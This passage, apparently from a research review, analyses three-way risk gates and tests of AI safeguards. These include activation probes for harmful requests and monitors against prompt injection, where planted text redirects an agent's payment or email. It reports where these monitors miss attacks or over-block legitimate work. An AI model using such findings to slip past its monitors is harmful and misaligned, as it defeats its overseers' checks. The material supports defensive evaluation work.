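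Edwards (2006), in *Investigation of Three-Group Classifiers to Fully Automate Detection and Classification*, describes the best rule, known as the ideal observer. This rule places each case on a plane with one of the two ratios on each axis, and three straight lines divide the plane into a region for each decision. The costs of the mistakes and the frequencies of the classes determine where the lines run. When all mistakes are equally costly and all classes equally common, each line marks the points where two of the classes are equally likely. For the payments, these lines are x = 1.5, y = 1.5 and x = y, which meet at a single point.

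Edwards was working on breast cancer screening. One program at the University of Chicago marked suspicious spots on mammograms, and another sorted known lesions into malignant and benign. Some of the marks were not lesions, and the second program had never been trained on such marks, so the researchers could not simply feed it the first program's output. They treated false detections as a third class, which also did not fall between the other two.

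Adding a third class makes the trade-offs between errors more complicated. A single curve describes every trade-off between the two error rates when there are two classes, but three classes have six error rates, one for each wrong entry in the first table above. The best trade-offs then form a surface with five degrees of freedom. By 2006 the project had not yet built a practical classifier of this kind, and Edwards thought that a simplified model might be more useful than the general one. An operator who uses only one score avoids these difficulties, and that may justify some extra errors if few cases belong to the third class.

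A single score can always encode the three decisions, for example by giving 10 to payments that the two-measure rule allows, 50 to those that need a signature and 90 to those it blocks, but it only records decisions the rule has already made. If missed fraud became twice as costly, the boundaries between the regions would move, and no new cut points on this score could reproduce the change.

### Probability and severity

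Many risk scores combine how likely harm is with how bad it would be. Suppose a score is the expected loss, which is the probability of harm multiplied by its size. A 50% chance of losing 2 and a 1% chance of losing 100 then both score 1. If a false block costs 1.5 and a review costs 0.9 and is always right, the expected costs are:

| Case | Allow | Block | Escalate | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
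| 50% chance of losing 2 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.90 | Block |
| 1% chance of losing 100 | 1.00 | 1.49 | 0.90 | Escalate |

Blocking does little damage in the first case because half of such cases are harmful. In the second, 99 out of 100 blocks would stop someone legitimate.

The two boundaries of the review band depend on different quantities. Escalating is better than allowing when the expected loss exceeds 0.9, regardless of how likely or how large the harm is. Blocking is better than escalating when 1.5 × (1 − p) is below 0.9, which means when the probability p is above 40%, regardless of how large the harm would be. A score of expected loss therefore works for choosing between allowing and escalating but not between escalating and blocking, while a score of probability alone works only for the latter choice.

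In this example, a gate that escalates both cases has a total loss of 1.80, slightly more than the 1.65 from the best actions. The gap grows when harm is small but nearly certain. A case that is sure to cause a loss of 1 if allowed also scores 1, but blocking it causes no loss, while reviewing it still causes a loss of 0.9.

Organizations often combine the two quantities more crudely, in a *risk matrix* with rows for frequency, columns for severity and a priority level in each cell. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of random pairs of hazards (for example, less than 10%). They can give the same rating to risks of very different size, or a higher rating to the smaller of two risks. When frequency and severity are negatively correlated, decisions based on a matrix can be worse than random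 ones.

A simple risk matrix can rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose that probability and severity both run from 0 to 1, that anything above 0.5 counts as high, and that a risk is "low" if neither is high and "medium" if exactly one is. Suppose also that probability and severity always add up to 0.75. A risk with a probability of 0.40 and a severity of 0.35 is then "low", with an expected loss of 0.14, while a risk with a probability of 0.70 and a severity of 0.05 is "medium", with an expected loss of 0.035. Under these assumptions, every "low" risk has a higher expected loss than every "medium" one.

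Eight to Late (2009), a weblog that explains Cox's argument, points out that such negative correlations are common, because many situations mix likely but minor risks with unlikely but serious ones. A gate may well face the same mixture. Exact numbers would remove the errors from coarse categories, since a true product ranks expected losses correctly, but the problem in the first table would remain because both products there were already exact.

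The hand-built scores for AI agents lose information in similar ways. AEGIS adds points for an untrustworthy agent to points for a sensitive resource, so 20 and 5 give the same total as 0 and 25. Quadri's KYA multiplies a subtotal by as much as 2 and caps the result at 100, so with the full multiplier, agents with subtotals of 50 and 90 both score 100. KYA records which multipliers it applied, so an auditor can recover some of the lost information. It also has a separate gate that checks each action against policies and can allow, block, flag or slow down the action, or remove sensitive data from it.

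### The dispute over CVSS

People in computer security have long argued about which decisions a severity score can settle. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Its base score combines how easily an attacker could exploit a flaw with how much damage would follow. According to the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 User Guide*, the base score covers only properties that stay constant over time and across users. Other metrics can adjust it for changing circumstances and a particular user's environment.

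CVSS is also used as a pass/fail test. According to the *User Guide*, to comply with the card industry's security standard, merchants who process credit cards must show that none of their systems has a vulnerability with a score of 4.0 or higher.

Art Manion, a contributor to CVSS, criticized it in the talk *Desperately Seeking Severity* (Manion, 2017). Aitel's mailing-list post *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever* (Aitel, 2019) drew attention to a critical paper from Carnegie Mellon University. CVSS does compress a lot, though the post's title is an exaggeration. Version 3 maps 2,592 combinations of base metrics onto a scale from 0.0 to 10.0 in steps of 0.1, which has only 101 values, so on average more than 25 combinations share each value.

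Manion later helped to write an alternative, the Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). Spring, Householder and colleagues (2021) present it in *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response*, arguing that "Decisions are not numbers." They complain that the CVSS standard gives no clear advice on how a score should inform a decision. They also note that the standard allows an error of half a point in each direction. If that error is normally distributed, a flaw that scores 8.9 has about a 40% chance of belonging above 9.0, where the "critical" band begins.

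SSVC replaces the score with a *decision tree*, a fixed series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to an action. An analyst considers whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, how exposed the affected system is, and what an attack would do to people's safety and the organization's mission. The possible actions are to defer the fix or to do it during regular maintenance, ahead of schedule or immediately. Suppliers who write a fix and organizations that install it have separate trees.

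In a pilot with nine known flaws, the trees often ranked them differently from CVSS:

| Flaw | CVSS base score | SSVC for the supplier | SSVC for the organization installing the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin pump that an attacker could make deliver a dose | 5.3 | Ahead of schedule | Ahead of schedule |
| Finance software that lets ordinary users reach privileged functions | 8.8 | Scheduled | Scheduled |
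| Web software under active attack | 10.0 | Immediate | Ahead of schedule |

The pump had a lower score than the finance software but received a more urgent response, because an attack on it could kill a patient and analysts could see how such an attack would work. They knew of no exploit for the finance software. The web flaw had one score but received two different decisions, one for the supplier and one for the installing organization, because they were in different positions. These comparisons confirm that SSVC uses different criteria from the score, but the pilot did not measure whether its decisions lead to fewer successful attacks.

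In the pilot, six analysts rated each flaw, and Spring and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.81 for whether anyone was exploiting the flaw but only 0.12 for the impact on safety. For the final decisions, it was 0.23 for suppliers and 0.30 for installing organizations. Analysts using a tree can still disagree, though the tree makes it easier to see where. Five of the six analysts had helped create the system, which probably raised the agreement scores. The team later revised the questions but did not repeat the test.

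*Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (2022), by Mell, Jonathan Spring (the lead author of SSVC) and colleagues, has since partly defended CVSS. It tested whether the much-criticized formula matches the opinions of the experts who maintain it. Twelve of those experts compared the severity of 66 combinations of metrics, which cover 90% of the flaws in the US national database. The researchers merged these judgements by a voting procedure and looked for the scores closest to CVSS that would fit them all. The CVSS scores differed from these by 0.13 points on average and by 0.40 at most.

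This is good evidence that the formula measures what its maintainers mean by severity, which addresses the complaint that nobody had justified the equation. It does not address the other complaint, because the experts judged how severe a flaw is, not what a particular organization should do about it, and a score that measures severity well can still be a poor basis for that decision.

### Low scores that are suspicious

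A score can also fail when risk does not rise steadily along the scale, even if there are only two true states and each kind of error does the same harm in every case. Suppose a website scores visitors by how erratically they behave, because many automated programs behave erratically. Some programs, however, are far more regular than any person. Legitimate visitors' scores might then have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and harmful programs' scores a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2.

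The likelihood ratio at score s is

½ × e^((3s² + 2s − 1)/8).

The likelihood ratio is 0.82 at a score of 1, so that score is slightly more typical of legitimate visitors. The ratio is 6.1 at −3, so a visitor far below the average is much more likely to be harmful than one at 1. It is lowest at −⅓ and rises in both directions. The condition in Karlin and Rubin's theorem therefore fails, as it does for any two normal distributions with different spreads, because the wider distribution has the higher density at both ends.

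With a base rate of 1% and the earlier costs of 100 for a false allow, 5 for a false block and 1 for a review, the best gate needs four cut points:

| Score | Best action |
|---|---|
| Below −4.60 | Block |
| −4.60 to −1.85 | Escalate |
| −1.85 to 1.18 | Allow |
| 1.18 to 3.94 | Escalate |
| Above 3.94 | Block |

An ordinary three-way gate with cut points at 1.18 and 3.94 would allow every visitor below −1.85, including 77 of every 1,000 harmful programs. Among 100,000 visitors, checking everyone in that range would take about 3,300 reviews and save about 7,700 in false allows. The operator might never discover this, because nobody checks the visitors with the lowest scores.

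### Unclear cases and unfamiliar ones

People tend to read a score in the middle of the scale as doubt, and Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons for doubt. *Ambiguity rejection* applies to cases where the model cannot separate the classes, for instance because they overlap. *Novelty rejection* applies to cases that are too different from anything in the training data. Such cases can arise because no training set covers every situation, a sensor breaks, the world changes, or someone has built an input to mislead the model.

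Suppose a gate must judge two cases. It has records of 1,000 cases like the first, 500 of them harmful, and of only two cases like the second, one of them harmful. It estimates a 50% probability of harm for both. If every rate of harm seemed equally likely before there were any records, there is a 95% probability that the true rate is between 47% and 53% for the first kind of case, and between 9% and 91% for the second.

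This difference doesn't change the best action for a single decision with fixed costs, because the expected costs depend only on the 50%. It does affect how much a review improves later decisions, beyond settling the case itself. If a reviewer finds that the unfamiliar case is harmful, the estimate for the next case of that kind rises from 50% to 60%. The same finding about the familiar case raises the estimate for the next familiar case by only 0.05 percentage points.

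The two cases also need different reviewers. A familiar but ambiguous case needs another fact, such as an answer from the user. An unfamiliar case may need a specialist who understands the new kind of action, and afterwards a new rule or more training data. If both arrive in the same queue with the same score, the reviewer first has to work out which kind of doubt caused the escalation.

Unfamiliar cases may also never reach the queue, because they won't necessarily score in the middle. In the example from the previous section, the likelihood ratio was e^(2s − 2). If an unfamiliar case scored −10, far below almost all the training data, the formula would give a ratio of about 1 to 3.6 billion, and the gate would allow the case. But the formula is only an extrapolation at that score, and the true ratio could be anything.

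Novelty and ambiguity usually require different detection methods. For novelty, Hendrickx and colleagues describe a separate filter that compares each case with the training data before the main model processes it. Developers can add this filter to an existing model, and the reason for each rejection is clear. But the filter has no access to the model's prediction, so it is of little use for detecting ambiguity. For that, a system can examine the model's confidence in its prediction, though this method is only as reliable as the confidence measure. A third design trains one model both to predict and to decline to predict. It can perform better because the two parts adapt to each other, but it is harder to build.

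Some systems combine signals about both into one number. Hasan, Mehedi and colleagues (2025), in *Sentra-Guard*, describe a filter for attacks on language models that adds up three weighted signals:

- the output of a classifier trained on known attacks
- a score for how closely the prompt resembles stored examples
- the output of a more general model, meant for prompts unlike the training data

Prompts with ambiguous combined scores go to a person. If three signals are weighted equally, a familiar borderline prompt might score 0.5 on each. A new kind of attack might score 0.30, 0.25 and 0.95, which also averages 0.5. The disagreement between the second prompt's signals strongly suggests that it is unusual, but averaging removes that information. The similarity signal may even lower the combined score of a new attack, since a prompt that resembles no known attack would presumably score low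 on it.

### What a better score can repair

One could reply that these examples only show problems with badly built scores. A designer could solve much of the problem by calculating the full posterior probability of harm and comparing the expected loss from each action, using the losses for the particular case.

Ranking visitors by posterior probability completely fixes the score on which very regular visitors were suspicious. It gives the same order as ranking them by their distance from −⅓, and two cut points on that distance replace four on the original scale. The designer needs labelled examples from the bottom of the scale to discover this, so somebody has to check a sample of the cases the gate would otherwise allow.

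Letting the cut points vary from case to case also solves the severity problem. In the notation of the previous section, the lower cut point is r/a and the upper is 1 − r/b, where a is now the size of the harm in that case. For the 1% chance of losing 100, the cut points on the probability are 0.9% and 40%, so the gate escalates. For the 50% chance of losing 2, the lower cut point would be 45%, above the upper one of 40%, so the review band disappears. The gate then blocks any case with a probability above 1.5/3.5, or about 43%, including this one.

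This works because the gate now uses two numbers, the probability of harm and its size, but somebody has to estimate both. A payment company at least knows the amount of each payment. Spring and colleagues doubt that their own field can estimate both numbers, because it has too little data and no agreement on how to measure the quantities involved.

With three true states, a full posterior has three probabilities that add up to 100%, so two of them can vary freely. If the states have an order like the one Karlin and Rubin assume, one score can still support the best decisions, but neighbouring states still overlap. In the first example, even a perfect calculation from the same score would get only 59% of cases right. If the states have no such order, as with the payments that need a signature, the gate needs both numbers.

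A posterior probability does not distinguish unclear cases from unfamiliar ones, because it can be 50% whether it is based on 1,000 cases or two. To distinguish them, the gate needs a second measurement, such as the width of the range around the estimate or the distance from the training data. No calculation can supply a fact the gate never observed, such as whether the user authorized the action.

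## Do scores on AI requests and agent actions separate the classes in experiments?

The earlier examples used invented overlapping distributions, but three studies from 2026 measured real scores. One score came from a language model's internal activity, another from the texts that influenced an agent's action, and the third was the confidence that agents stated in their own answers. Each score carried some information about the right decision, but none came close to separating the classes cleanly.

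### Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

A language model represents each request as long lists of numbers, called *activations*, which it recomputes in every layer. A *probe* is a formula that converts activations into a single score. Probes often distinguish harmful prompts from ordinary ones very well. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tests whether they still do when both prompts concern the same topic. For example, a request to analyse a malicious program after an attack and a request to adapt it for a new attack use much the same vocabulary, but a gate should allow the first and block the second.

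Schwarz built a probe for each of five open models, which have between 7 and 32 billion parameters:

1. Schwarz ran 100 harmful prompts and 100 ordinary ones through the model and recorded the highest value that each activation reached at any point in the prompt.
2. Subtracting the average for the ordinary prompts from the average for the harmful ones gave a direction v, which points from "harmless" towards "harmful".
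3. The score of a new prompt x with recorded activations z(x) is the product v · z(x), which measures how far the prompt lies in that direction.
4. On another 200 prompts, Schwarz picked the layer with the highest AUC and set the cut point so that about 95% of harmful prompts would score above it.

The probes were then tested on 320 new harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones from XSTest, a collection meant to provoke needless refusals. The AUC was at least 0.996 for every model.

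The main test used 70 *matched pairs*. Each pair has one harmful and one harmless request, with the same topic and a similar form but different tasks for the model. A language model drafted the requests, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled all of them. The probes and cut points did not change.

| Model | AUC, broad test | AUC, matched pairs | Pairs ranked correctly (of 70) | Harmful requests blocked (of 70) | Harmless requests blocked (of 70) |
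|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 58 | 70 | 69 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 62 | 69 | 69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 65 | 66 | 57 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 65 | 70 | 68 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 65 | 66 | 48 |

The cut points still caught 94–100% of the harmful requests in the pairs, but they also blocked 69–99% of the harmless ones. The same cut points had blocked at most 3 of 250 harmless prompts on XSTest, where harmless prompts scored much lower.

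Raising the cut points helps, but it doesn't separate the classes cleanly. Schwarz chose new cut points on four fifths of the pairs, tested them on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every pair had been used for testing. The balanced error, the average of the false-negative and false-positive rates, was still between 23% and 33%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The two error rates therefore total between 46% and 66%, compared with 32% at the best cut point in the earlier example with normal curves. By the same reasoning as in that example, to bring the total down to 10%, a three-way gate on the Llama score would have to escalate at least about 56% of the harmless requests in these pairs and at least about 56% of the harmful ones.

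### Why ranking each pair correctly is not enough

The Llama probe ranked 58 of 70 pairs correctly, yet no cut point on its score worked well. A small example shows how this can happen:

| Pair | Harmless request | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 |
| B | 30 | 40 |
| C | 50 | 60 |

The harmful request scores higher than the harmless one in every pair, but no single threshold separates the two classes. Blocking scores of 15 or higher stops two of the three harmless requests, while blocking only scores of 55 or higher lets through two of the three harmful ones. A threshold of 35 blocks one harmless request and lets one harmful request through. No threshold brings the balanced error below one third, and the AUC, which compares every harmful request with every harmless one, is only 0.67.

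Pair ranking measures whether someone who sees both requests can tell which is worse. A gate receives one request at a time and has to compare its score with a fixed threshold.

Schwarz's results are consistent with a score that has two parts, one that depends on the topic and one that depends on the requested action. The topic part is similar for both requests in a pair, so comparing them mostly cancels it out. But it varies between pairs, so a harmless request on one topic can score higher than a harmful request on another.

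We can estimate how much the two requests in a pair share. Assume that both classes have normally distributed scores with the same spread. Let d be the distance between their means in standard deviations, and let ρ be the correlation between the two scores in a pair. Then

AUC = Φ(d/√2)

pair ranking = Φ(d/√(2(1 − ρ))).

For Llama, an AUC of 0.701 and a pair ranking of 0.829 give d ≈ 0.75 and a correlation of ρ ≈ 0.69, so the requests in a pair share about 70% of the variation in their scores. The formulas predict a balanced error of Φ(−d/2), or about 35%, close to the 33% Schwarz measured. For the largest model, Qwen 2.5 32B, they give a correlation of 0.46 and predict an error of 22%, compared with the 23% Schwarz measured.

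This calculation cannot show that the shared part is the topic. But Schwarz also shuffled the harmless requests among pairs in the same category. For four of the five models, the real pairs were ordered correctly more often than the shuffled ones, and the result for the fifth was borderline. This suggests that the requests in a pair probably share something narrower than a broad category of harm.

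### What the probes had learned

Schwarz also trained two simple classifiers on the same broad prompts, using only the frequencies of words or of short strings of letters. The classifiers reached AUCs of 0.976 and 0.987 on the broad test but only 0.535 and 0.567 on the matched pairs, barely better than chance. Vocabulary alone is almost enough to separate the classes in the broad test, so a near-perfect AUC on such data is weak evidence that a probe can recognize a harmful request.

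More elaborate classifiers, trained on the same broad prompts and activations, made the opposite mistake. With cut points set by the same rule, they caught only 20–67% of the harmful requests in the pairs, though they blocked at most 21% of the harmless ones. Some also ranked requests better. For four of the five models, logistic regression, a standard method for weighting many features, had a balanced error below 20% once Schwarz refitted its cut point. A score built from these activations can therefore have a lower error than 23–33%.

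Training on matched pairs made a much larger difference. For the three models Schwarz tested this way, classifiers trained on some of the pairs reached an AUC of 0.980–0.995 on the others, with a balanced error of 4–11%. They also had an AUC of at least 0.93 on two separate collections of 120 and 217 pairs, so the activations contained information that the original probes did not use.

It is less clear what this information was. Schwarz trained a word-counting classifier on matched pairs, and it reached an AUC of 0.955. Using activations did not measurably improve on such text-based methods. The language model that wrote the pairs may have phrased harmful requests in a recognizable way, which would make them easier to detect than requests from real users.

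Better reference data also helped, even without labels from the matched pairs. Schwarz assembled 4,082 requests in 43 categories and fitted two methods that account for how activations vary together. On the part of this collection used to set the cut points, the methods blocked 565 of 595 harmful requests and only 1 of 479 harmless ones. With the same cut points, they caught 87–97% of harmful requests in the 70 matched pairs and blocked 13–26% of harmless ones. On the other collections, they caught as few as 56% of harmful requests. These results are a large improvement over the original probes, but an operator who had seen only the first result would have expected almost no false blocks.

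Three of the five original probes met all the criteria that Schwarz set in advance for calling the failure an "Entanglement Wall". The other two gave mixed evidence, mainly because their balanced error could plausibly be below 20%. Three more collections of pairs showed the same drop in AUC, but Schwarz built those too, and no second person checked the labels.

Schwarz used a language model in place of a second reviewer, and it agreed with 94% of the labels. Removing the disputed pairs barely changed the results. But the model classified only 72% of pairs as having the same form of request, so the pairs were less closely matched than intended.

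### Influence and authorization

A harmful request to a chatbot contains the words that make it harmful, but whether an agent's action is harmful may depend on whether the user authorized it, as in the earlier branch deletion. Agents also read emails, web pages and the output of other software, where an attacker may have planted text to redirect them. Some defences therefore measure how strongly outside text influenced an action.

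*Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) points out that outside text also influences legitimate actions. If a user asks an agent to send money to Alice without giving her account number, the agent has to look it up. The number then shapes the transfer, but the user still chose Alice. If planted text makes the agent pay Mallory instead, outside text has again shaped the transfer, but the user didn't authorize it.

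Their score follows the published description of a defence called CausalArmor, whose code was not available. To compute it, they remove one source of text at a time and measure how much support the proposed action loses. The score is the support from the user's request minus the support from untrusted text, so an action with a lower score looks more like an attack.

The researchers built 24 cases, six each for sending money, sending an email, adding a person to a calendar event and adding a user to Slack. Each case has a version in which the user supplies a needed value, such as the account number, and one in which a legitimate tool supplies the same value. The action, its effect and the user's permission are the same in both. Another version replaces the action with an unauthorized one of the same type. Two language models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, each served as the scorer.

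Moving the value from the user to the tool made all 24 cases look more like attacks under both scorers. With Llama, support from the user's request fell by 0.43 on average and support from the tool rose by 0.75, which lowered the score by 1.18; with Gemma, the score fell by 1.01. Nearly all of this change came from the value the researchers had moved, so the score was correctly measuring influence.

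The attacks also lowered the score. On average, unauthorized actions scored 0.53 lower than authorized ones that used a looked-up value with Llama, and 0.46 lower with Gemma. But the harmless change of source moved the score farther on average than the loss of authorization did, by 0.65 with Llama and 0.50 with Gemma. The harmless change had the larger effect in 23 of the 24 cases with Llama but only 14 with Gemma.

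Ahad and colleagues then tried every possible cut point on each scorer's results:

| Cut point | Scorer | Authorized actions flagged (of 48) | Unauthorized actions flagged (of 48) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 0 | Llama | 30 | 36 |
| Score of 0 | Gemma | 35 | 44 |
| Set so that no harmless case is flagged | Llama | 0 | 12 |
| Set so that no harmless case is flagged | Gemma | 0 | 18 |

With no false alarms, the score caught 25.0% of unauthorized actions with Llama and 37.5% with Gemma. At a threshold of 0, it caught most unauthorized actions but also flagged most authorized ones.

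Better calibration would not fix this problem. How much outside text influences an action is separate from whether the action is authorized, just as the signs of fraud were separate from the size of the commitment in the earlier payment example. Authorized actions can depend heavily on outside text or hardly at all, so a score that measures only this dependence spreads them over much of its range.

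The researchers supplied the unauthorized actions themselves rather than letting an agent choose them, so the results describe the score and not how often agents go wrong. Even in ordinary tasks, however, the user's request did not always have more influence than outside text. In 25 harmless benchmark tasks, it had more influence in 75% of decisions where the user had supplied the needed value, but in only 17% of those where the agent had to look it up. These percentages are very rough because they come from just 29 decisions in total.

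A monitor called AgentWatcher instead has a language model assess the influential text against written rules. When outside text agreed with the user, AgentWatcher flagged 21 of 24 unauthorized actions and only 4 of 24 authorized ones, a much better separation than any cut point gave. When outside text contradicted the user, it flagged all 48 actions. Stopping an agent that has just read contradictory instructions may be sensible, but it also stops the action the user asked for. In a separate test on 200 inputs, AgentWatcher reduced successful attacks from 16% to 0%, but it also reduced completed tasks from 60% to 28%.

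### A stricter check that blocked no more attacks

AttriGuard, another defence in the study, has two stages. It first works out what the agent would do if outside text had less control over it. An action that exactly matches this reference passes automatically, and most others go to a second, more flexible check. Ahad and colleagues ran authorized and unauthorized versions of the 24 cases ten times each, with outside text that contradicted the user:

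| | Authorized actions (of 240) | Unauthorized actions (of 240) |
|---|---|---|
| Passed automatically | 70 | 138 |
| Reached the second check | 169 | 101 |
| Blocked by the second check | 112 | 86 |
| Blocked in total | 113 | 87 |

The second check blocked 85% of the unauthorized actions that reached it and 66% of the authorized ones. But only 42% of unauthorized actions reached it, compared with 70% of authorized ones, so AttriGuard as a whole blocked 36% of unauthorized actions and 47% of authorized ones.

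The 240 runs of each type come from only 24 cases, so the difference is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval ranges from 36 percentage points fewer blocks for unauthorized actions to 15 points more. AttriGuard may block legitimate actions more often than unauthorized ones, but the experiment gives no evidence that it blocks unauthorized actions more often. The experiment also does not explain why so many unauthorized actions matched the reference.

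A three-way gate can fail in the same way, because even accurate reviewers never see the harmful cases that score below the lower cut point. If AttriGuard's second check had received all 240 unauthorized actions and blocked 85% of them, it would have stopped about 204 instead of 86. The share blocked might differ, though, for actions that match the reference.

AttriGuard did better when agents worked through whole tasks. The researchers ran 14 tasks with contradictory outside text, five times each with AttriGuard and five times each without it. The unauthorized outcome occurred in 17 of 70 runs without AttriGuard and in 2 of 70 with it. The outcome the user wanted occurred in 38 runs without it and 47 with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

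The consequences of a block depended on what the agent did next. In 12 of the 13 runs where AttriGuard blocked an unauthorized action, the agent went on to do what the user had asked. None of the nine runs where it blocked an authorized action produced the result the user wanted. A false block can therefore cause a task to fail.

### Confidence as a score

An agent's confidence in its own work is a natural score for deciding what people should review. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this score on 16 AI systems and 750 cases from a clinical audit, which checks past patient records against medical standards. A typical question is whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent has to find the relevant measurements, apply the medical criteria, then give a verdict and state its confidence as a percentage.

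The gate accepts verdicts whose confidence score reaches a cut point and sends the rest to a clinician, so a higher score means less risk. It has only one cut point because it never blocks. The AUC for distinguishing correct verdicts from wrong ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.71.

| System | Correct verdicts | AUC of confidence | Correct among the more confident half | Share reviewed to meet a 76% target |
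|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 0.680 | 83.1% | 22.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.681 | 83.7% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.601 | 79.2% | 39.2% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 66.4% | 0.711 | 79.8% | 61.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 0.563 | 74.5% | 100% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more reviews to meet the same target because its confidence predicted its mistakes less well. Across all 16 systems, accuracy was almost unrelated to the AUC of confidence. The review shares depend on the assumption that clinicians resolve 90% of the cases they receive, which Chatrath and colleagues did not test.

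Even with the better scores, a clinician who reviewed the less confident half of the agent's verdicts would agree with most of them. If 72.5% of Sonnet 5's verdicts are correct overall and 83.7% are correct in the more confident half, about 61% must be correct in the less confident half. About 16% of the verdicts accepted without review would still be wrong.

Some systems also stated too few confidence levels for a useful choice of cut points. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated only five different values, and no cut point short of reviewing every case met the target. Qwen 3.7 Plus had the highest AUC, but the nearest available cut point overshot the target and sent 62% of cases to review.

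The audit allows four verdicts: "yes", "no", "indeterminate" because the record lacks the necessary data, and "indeterminate" because the case is medically ambiguous. Missing data made "indeterminate" the correct verdict in 123 of the 750 cases, and medical ambiguity did so in 27. An agent that correctly gives either "indeterminate" verdict has succeeded, and the gate can accept its answer like any other.

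This separates doubt about the patient from doubt about the answer. An agent may be 95% confident that a record lacks the blood tests needed to answer a question, and a clinician with the same record could probably do no more. Another agent may answer "yes" with 55% confidence because it had trouble applying the criteria, and a review could help in that case. If the gate instead used the probability of kidney injury as its score, both cases could score near the middle of the scale, although only the second needs a reviewer.

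Confidence handles these two cases better, but a given confidence level still has to correspond to the same chance of being correct for every verdict. Chatrath and colleagues used one cut point for all four verdicts. If "yes" verdicts at 90% confidence were correct more often than "indeterminate" verdicts at 90%, that cut point would be too strict for the first group or too lenient for the second.

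Cut points can also fail on new cases from the same source. The researchers chose them on half of the 750 cases and tested them on the other half, for 31 reliability targets and all 16 systems. Of the cut points chosen to just meet the target on the first half, only 46% passed a statistical test on the second. Adding a safety margin of five percentage points raised this to 95% but required more reviews.

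### From chosen cases to ordinary traffic

Schwarz and Ahad's team chose cases that would be hard for the scores they tested. Holding the topic or the action fixed helps show what a score responds to because it rules out other explanations, but the results are a poor basis for estimating how often a gate will make mistakes, since nobody knows what share of ordinary traffic resembles these cases.

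Schwarz's figures show how much this share matters. The Llama probe blocked 69 of 70 harmless requests in the matched pairs and none of 250 in XSTest. If 1% of a service's legitimate requests resembled the pairs and the rest resembled XSTest, the probe would block about 1% of legitimate requests. If half resembled the pairs, as might happen at a company whose customers analyse malicious software, it would block about 49%. Both percentages are illustrations rather than forecasts, because zero blocks in 250 prompts is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.5%, and XSTest is not a sample of ordinary requests either.

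The clinical audit is closer to ordinary work than the other two studies. Its cases follow the natural mix of verdicts among the patients. It is also larger, with 750 cases, compared with 70 pairs and 24 cases in the main tests of the other two. But the audit covers a single task in which the agent only gives an opinion, so its error rates may not apply to agents that move money or delete files.

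Other research offers some support for the mechanisms. Schwarz cites work by Sadhu and colleagues on regulatory compliance, in which probes often picked up broad signs of a violation but failed to apply the relevant rule to the situation. Ahad and colleagues cite another project, Agent-Sentry, which found harmless agent actions whose details came entirely from retrieved text. Schwarz's five models are fairly small and date from 2024 and early 2025, and they are too few to show whether larger models separate the pairs better.

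Hard cases can also make a score look better than it is. The harmful and harmless requests in Schwarz's pairs use different words, which gives a classifier some basis for telling them apart. It would have none if the requests differed only in whether the user was authorized to make them.

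## What have three-way gates recorded in use?

Researchers or vendors have published counts for three-way gates in hospitals, age checks and coding agents. For cases in the middle group, hospitals take another blood sample, age checks require a document, and coding agents' gates usually pass the action to a slower model.

### Suspected heart attacks

Almost a million people a year visit UK emergency departments with chest pain, according to *High-sensitivity cardiac troponin and the early rule out of myocardial infarction* (Chapman and Mills, 2020). As few as 1 in 10 of these patients are having a heart attack. To find them, doctors measure *troponin*, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood.

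A single troponin reading could serve as an ordinary risk score with two cut points. The European Society of Cardiology instead recommends a rule called the 0/1-hour algorithm, which uses two blood samples taken an hour apart. *An international, stepped wedge, cluster-randomized trial investigating the 0/1-h algorithm* gives these cut points for troponin T, in nanograms per litre:

| Result | Condition |
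|---|---|
| Rule out | First reading below 12 and a change of less than 3, or first reading below 5 if the pain began more than three hours earlier |
| Rule in | First reading of 52 or more, or a change of 5 or more |
| Observe | All other patients |

Ruling out a heart attack corresponds to allowing, and the doctor may send the patient home after excluding other dangerous causes of chest pain. Ruling one in corresponds to blocking, and the doctor treats the patient as probably having a heart attack. In the trial, doctors may overrule the algorithm whenever they think it necessary.

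The gate also uses the change between the two readings. A patient with readings of 20 and 21 goes to observation, while the algorithm rules in a patient with readings of 20 and 26. Chronic illness can keep troponin high for a long time, but a rise within an hour suggests that heart muscle is being damaged now.

*Diagnostic validation of a novel high-sensitivity cardiac troponin T assay* shows how much the second sample adds. It covers 1,415 patients and a newer version of the test, which needs its own cut points (112 instead of 52 for ruling in on the first reading, for example). Adding up its published counts gives:

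| Evidence | Ruled out | Undecided | Ruled in |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sample only | 316 patients, 1 heart attack | 944 patients, 83 heart attacks | 155 patients, 87 heart attacks |
| Both samples | 769 patients, 4 heart attacks | 412 patients, 30 heart attacks | 234 patients, 137 heart attacks |

The first sample settles a third of the cases and the second raises this to 71%, but missed heart attacks increase from one to four out of 171. All four were type 2 heart attacks, in which the heart muscle gets too little oxygen for a reason other than a newly blocked artery.

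The upper boundary is much less accurate. Of the 234 patients the algorithm ruled in, 97 were not having a heart attack. Many of those 97 may still have needed a doctor's attention, since 13.5% of the patients ruled in by the first sample died within a year, compared with 0.9% of all those ruled out. But the 13.5% includes patients who were having heart attacks, so it doesn't show how ill the others were.

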